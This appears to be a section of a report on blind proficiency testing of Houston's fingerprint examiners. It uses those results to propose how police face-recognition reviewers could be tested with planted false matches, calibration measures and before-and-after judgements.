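### What the fingerprint tests found

Houston's examiners report a database match as an investigative lead, according to CSAFE, a forensic research centre at Iowa State University. Their work therefore resembles that of a face-search reviewer. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed 376 prints from 144 test cases. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

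| Was the right person on the candidate list? | Examiner's decision | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Matched the print to him | 124 |
| Yes | Reported no match | 2 |
| No, although he was in the database | Reported no match | 152 |
| No, because he was not in the database | Reported no match | 68 |
| No search, usually because the print was too poor | None | 30 |

In the study by Gardner and colleagues, no examiner matched a print to the wrong person, but only 51% of the prints led to the correct answer, mostly because of the software. When the right person was in the database, the software listed him as a candidate only 41.7% of the time. Examiners found him in 124 of the 126 cases where he was listed.

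Hundl and colleagues reported that all 901 tests completed across the laboratory by the end of 2018 were satisfactory. They counted a fingerprint case as satisfactory even if the software left the right person off the list, which is fair to the examiner. But a detective needs to know how often "no match" is reported for someone who is in the database, which happened in 154 of the 222 "no match" results. That share would have been lower if the Division had planted fewer people in the database, but a detective who took "no match" to mean "not in the database" would often have been wrong.

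Houston's examiners made no false matches, which is encouraging, but the tests did not deliberately include close look-alikes. The wrong candidates were whichever strangers the local database returned. Brandon Mayfield's print came from a search of 47 million people, so these tests provide little evidence of how Houston's examiners would have handled it.

Houston seems to have cut back this part of the programme. Its target in 2018 was ten fingerprint comparison tests a month, or about 5% of the casework. Charts in Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) appear to show only nine in all of 2025, along with 29 blind verifications, in which a second examiner works without seeing the first one's conclusion. Blind verification on real cases can't reveal a mistake that both examiners make, because it detects only disagreements. Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC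 Quality Manual* (2025) still lists blind testing among the laboratory's ways of monitoring competence.

### Why announced tests can overstate ability

Accredited forensic laboratories must take part in proficiency tests, but nearly all of these are announced. Examiners who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, ask a colleague or spend longer on each print. RS&A's *Test Information* schedules one supplier's 2026 fingerprint test to be sent out on 10 August and the results to be entered on 6 November. That allows almost three months, which is longer than an examiner with a backlog of burglaries can spend on each case.

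The prints may also be too easy. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a commercial test. The prints were high quality, and the examiners found the test relatively easy. Someone can do well on such a test without being able to recognise a print that is too poor to use.

Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received some samples as declared tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. Laboratories have better equipment now, but that does not remove their incentive to take extra care during a test.

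Disguised tests can also affect ordinary work, because any case might be a test. Hundl and colleagues cite research suggesting that blind testing can reduce errors by as much as 46%, depending on the bias and penalties involved. If the effect is anywhere near that large, a laboratory's test results reflect how it works while the programme is running, and its work may get worse if the tests stop.

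Announced tests still measure what a reviewer can do at her best, and they can include far more cases in an afternoon than an agency could hide in a year's work. Using both announced and disguised tests helps identify the cause of a problem. If a reviewer rejects nearly all look-alikes in an announced test but accepts many in disguised cases of equal difficulty, she probably needs more time or fewer interruptions. If she accepts many in both, she needs much better instruction or a different job.

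An agency could test face-search reviewers with questions about what a match permits, faces that its own software has confused, and images too poor to judge. It could record each judgement before and after the reviewer sees the software's result.

### Questions about what a match permits

Describing a case and asking the reviewer or investigator what they would do next, and why, is a better test than asking whether a match is evidence. A yes-or-no question on that point would not have exposed Donald Bussa's mistake about the line-up.

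| Situation | A good answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A search names a man, and an eyewitness then picks him from a line-up | Look for evidence that does not depend on his face | Counting one resemblance twice |
| A search names a man, and his phone was in the shop during the theft | Treat the phone as independent evidence and consider a warrant, with the search report attached | Distrusting every match, however well supported |
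| The probe image comes from a fake identity card | Find out whether the thief is the person in the photograph | Assuming that a correct match identifies the culprit |
| Another police force sends a name without a picture | Ask for the probe image and the full report | Relying on a search that nobody in the force has seen |

The second situation matters because an officer could otherwise get full marks by always asking for more evidence. A lawyer should write the answers for each jurisdiction. The marker should score the reason separately from the action. An officer who rejects the line-up because "the policy says so" knows the rule, but may still accept a witness who recognises the suspect from the same security footage.

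### Faces the software has confused

Ordinary pairs of strangers would make the test too easy. A reviewer mostly sees people whom the software has found similar, so the test should use the software's own false matches, as the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues did. The tester should choose them at the threshold the agency uses.

Suppose an agency has good photographs of 20,000 people. The photographs form about 200 million pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software will wrongly match about 200 of those pairs, which is plenty for a test. At a much stricter setting, the agency would need more photographs or pairs borrowed from other agencies that use the same software.

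Someone must check every pair by another method, such as fingerprints, before it goes into the test. If a man has been arrested under two names, a correct match between his two records will look false, and a reviewer who recognised him would lose a mark. Such pairs score very high, so they could make up many of the apparent false matches at a strict setting.

Police reviewers also need practice with whole candidate lists. To make a list that doesn't include the person searched for, a tester can choose someone with several photographs, remove them all from a copy of the gallery, and search that copy with one of them. The software will return the look-alikes it would return in a real case where the culprit wasn't in the gallery. Other lists should include the person searched for. If the reviewer doesn't know how many lists include the right person, she can't do well by always choosing someone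 or by always answering "none of them".

### Images that nobody should judge

For some images, the reviewer should decline to identify anyone, because the picture does not show enough to tell the culprit from a look-alike. Although the tester knows who is in the picture, a reviewer who names that person correctly may only have guessed.

To choose these images, a tester could film volunteers with a typical shop camera at several distances, then ask the agency's best examiners to compare the footage with photos of the volunteers and of look-alikes. If the examiners, working separately, do no better than chance below a certain face size, the right answer for smaller faces is to decline. The test should also include some poor-looking but usable images, and some sharp ones that lack useful detail because of sunglasses or editing. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by declining whenever a picture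 looked bad.

How the tester scores inconclusive answers can greatly change a reviewer's error rate. In 51 blind firearms cases, Houston's examiners produced no unsatisfactory results but gave inconclusive answers to 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Their error rate on those comparisons was therefore zero if inconclusive answers are acceptable and 40.3% if they count as errors. Neither figure means much unless somebody decided beforehand which comparisons contained enough detail for a conclusion.

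It is easy to confuse inconclusive results with incorrect ones. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) states that the worst fingerprints in the Houston tests were 370% more likely than good ones to produce incorrect conclusions. But that figure is based on inconclusive results, which rose from 4.5% for good prints to 16.7% for the worst. Missed matches rose from 27.8% to 52.4%, less than double.

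For face-search reviewers, an agency could record each kind of answer separately:

| Image and true answer | "Same person" | "Different people" | Declines to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable, same person | Correct | Miss | Too cautious |
| Usable, different people | False match | Correct | Too cautious |
| Unusable, either answer | Unsupported, even if true | Unsupported, even if true | Correct |

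Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as "different people", which is reasonable for a system that lets nobody through when the match is in doubt. But in a test of knowledge, this scoring would give the same mark to a reviewer who noticed that two men had different ears and a reviewer who had no idea.

### Before and after the verdict

In the last part, the reviewer records her answer and her confidence before seeing the software's decision. The system locks the first answer, shows her the decision and lets her answer again. Suppose she rejects 52 of 60 false matches at first, but only 45 after the software labels them possible matches. The first number measures how well she compares faces, and the drop of seven measures how often she abandoned a correct answer after seeing the software's decision.

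The test must include some pairs that the software rejected, or the reviewer could work out the software's verdict from a pair's presence in the test. The software should also be right about most of the other pairs, because a reviewer who notices that it is often wrong may become more sceptical than she is at work.

Asking the reviewer for an answer before she sees the system's verdict may change her behaviour, since people do not like to contradict themselves. If the agency normally shows the verdict immediately, the test should present some pairs that way too.

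### Two reviewers with the same score

Suppose two reviewers, Clarke and Moss, each judge 300 pairs of faces, half of which are true matches. For each pair, they also state how likely they are to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

| Image quality | Pairs | Correct answers, each reviewer | Clarke's average confidence | Moss's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 95 | 95% | 75% |
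| Moderate | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| Poor | 100 | 55 | 55% | 75% |
| All | 300 | 225 (75%) | 75% | 75% |

Clarke and Moss have the same overall accuracy and the same average confidence. Moss even looks perfectly calibrated, meaning that his confidence matches how often he is right, but he is too doubtful about sharp images and far too sure about poor ones. Clarke knows when she is likely to be wrong, but this shows only in the rows for each level of image quality.

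An investigator who follows up only answers given with at least 70% confidence will use 200 of Clarke's answers, of which 30 are wrong, and all 300 of Moss's, of which 75 are wrong. He can't tell which of Moss's answers to doubt, because Moss's confidence is always the same. All 45 extra errors come from the poor images, on which Moss does little better than chance.

A common way to sum up calibration in one number is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If each reviewer gives the same confidence to every pair in a row, the scores are:

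Clarke: (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 3 ≈ 0.16

Moss: 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

The gap is small even though only one of the two reviewers understands the limits of an image, so an agency should look at the whole table. The untrained people Merino and colleagues tested were more like Moss. Their accuracy dropped to chance, but they remained almost as certain of their answers.

Clarke may only have learned to distrust blur, which is useful but would not help her with a sharp photograph of a close look-alike. The tester should therefore also compare her confidence on the planted false matches with her accuracy on them. Whether she is less confident where she is more likely to be wrong matters more than the exact percentages, because a test has more look-alikes than ordinary work, and a reviewer who is well calibrated in ordinary work may be overconfident in the test.

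### How many false matches to plant

A reviewer who catches five out of five planted false matches has a perfect score, but five is too few to show much. If she misses a share *m* of false matches and her answers are independent, her chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives her a 5% chance of a perfect score is:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this an upper bound at 95% confidence.

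| False matches planted, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A reviewer as weak as the untrained volunteers, who accepted 21% of the hardest false matches, would catch all of five such matches about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). Her chance of catching all of 59 would be roughly one in a million.

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, however, because someone who misses only 1% of false matches would still miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. An agency could instead plant 93 false matches and allow one miss, which also brings the bound to about 5%. It should set the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise, a manager could keep adding cases until a favourite reviewer passes.

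The same arithmetic applies to Houston. Its examiners ran about 220 searches in which every candidate was the wrong person, and they accepted none of the candidates. Their combined false match rate in such searches could still be as high as 1.4%. CSAFE counted 17 examiners in the unit in 2018. If they had shared these searches equally, each would have had about 13, and a perfect record on 13 is consistent with an individual rate as high as about 21%, so the programme measures the unit's performance much more precisely than any one examiner's.

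These bounds assume that the planted cases are a random sample of the false matches that reviewers meet. If a tester picks only the closest look-alikes, a good reviewer may have a higher miss rate in the test than at work. The same pair of brothers shown five times counts as one case. For candidate lists, the tester should count each list as one case, because a list of fifty strangers gives the reviewer only one chance to answer "none of them".

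### What override rates reveal

Agencies can collect one number without planting any cases. The override rate is the share of the software's matches that a reviewer rejects, and a manager might take a high rate as proof of independence or a low rate as proof of automation bias. Here are two invented reviewers who have each checked 1,000 matches, 100 of them false:

| Reviewer | False matches rejected | True matches rejected | Override rate |
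|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% |
| Careless | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |

The careless reviewer rejects one match in ten, regardless of who it shows. She catches only a tenth of the errors and rejects 90 good leads, yet her override rate looks ideal because it equals the software's error rate. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made the combined result worse by overriding correct decisions.

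A very low rejection rate can prove that a reviewer is accepting false matches. If 10% of the matches are false and she rejects only 2%, she must have accepted false matches in at least 8% of the cases she checked. The agency can show this only if it knows how often the software is wrong on the agency's own cases, and it usually needs known-answer tests to find out. A sudden change in the rejection rate is also worth investigating, because the reviewer may be tired, the software may have a new version, or the force may have started submitting better pictures.

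Disagreement between two people is just as ambiguous. The FBI's fingerprint unit had years of verifications without a reported dispute before the Mayfield error. In Houston's firearms section, examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 blind verifications. This suggests that hiding the first examiner's answer makes the second opinion more independent, but the laboratories were doing different work. OSAC (2025) still lists the comparison of blind and ordinary verification as needing research.

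### Cost, ethics and reviewers who learn the test

Cost is the usual objection to blind testing, and staff time costs more than supplies. Houston spent $20 on materials for its fingerprint tests in 2018, compared with $6,060 on commercial proficiency tests for the same section. Five people shared the work across the laboratory, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston managed without a substantial budget increase, but that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find it hard to do the same. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) notes that adoption has been slow.

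An announced test of face pairs takes much less time. Most of the volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues judged 12 pairs within ten minutes. At that pace, 120 pairs would take each reviewer less than two hours, though a trained examiner would want longer. Small agencies may run too few searches for regular disguised tests. Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, so Houston's rate of 5% would give them one disguised test about every two years. Such agencies could send their searches to a shared team that handles enough cases to make testing worthwhile.

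**Ethics.** A disguised test can harm someone if the reviewer makes the mistake it is designed to catch. When she accepts a stranger from the real gallery, her report links an innocent person to a crime that never happened. The quality team must stop the report before it reaches an investigator who does not know about the test, and delete the name from any record that might later make that person look like a suspect. Tests also use photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Volunteers are preferable where there are enough, and an agency needs a lawful basis to use custody photographs.

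Staff may resent being deceived. Houston tells its staff that the programme exists and rewards them for finding its flaws. An agency could respond to a first poor result with mentoring or a lighter workload, but it shouldn't let a reviewer keep sending names to investigators after repeated tests show that she can't reject look-alikes.

Invented crimes are never quite like real ones. Houston's analysts, for example, thought some fake prints were "too good". Solved cases could supply more realistic images, if DNA or a reliable alibi has established who was in the picture. But police solve easier cases more often, so a test made only of solved cases would probably be too easy. A mixture of solved cases and staged footage would be better than either alone. The agency can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected were tests, and compare their results on those with their results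 on the rest.

**Learning the test.** The test is supposed to teach reviewers that a line-up does not confirm a match, but a reviewer may remember only that the man with the scar is the wrong answer. This is a bigger problem for faces than for fingerprints, because people remember faces far more easily than ridge patterns. Houston's managers had only five false identities to use, and tried not to give an examiner several cases with the same one. A face-search team would soon recognise five volunteers.

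Hundl and colleagues suggest that laboratories could exchange test materials. Police forces that use the same software could likewise exchange false matches, which would give each force more unfamiliar faces and let them compare results. They would have to replace the false matches after every software upgrade anyway, because the new version would confuse different pairs of people.
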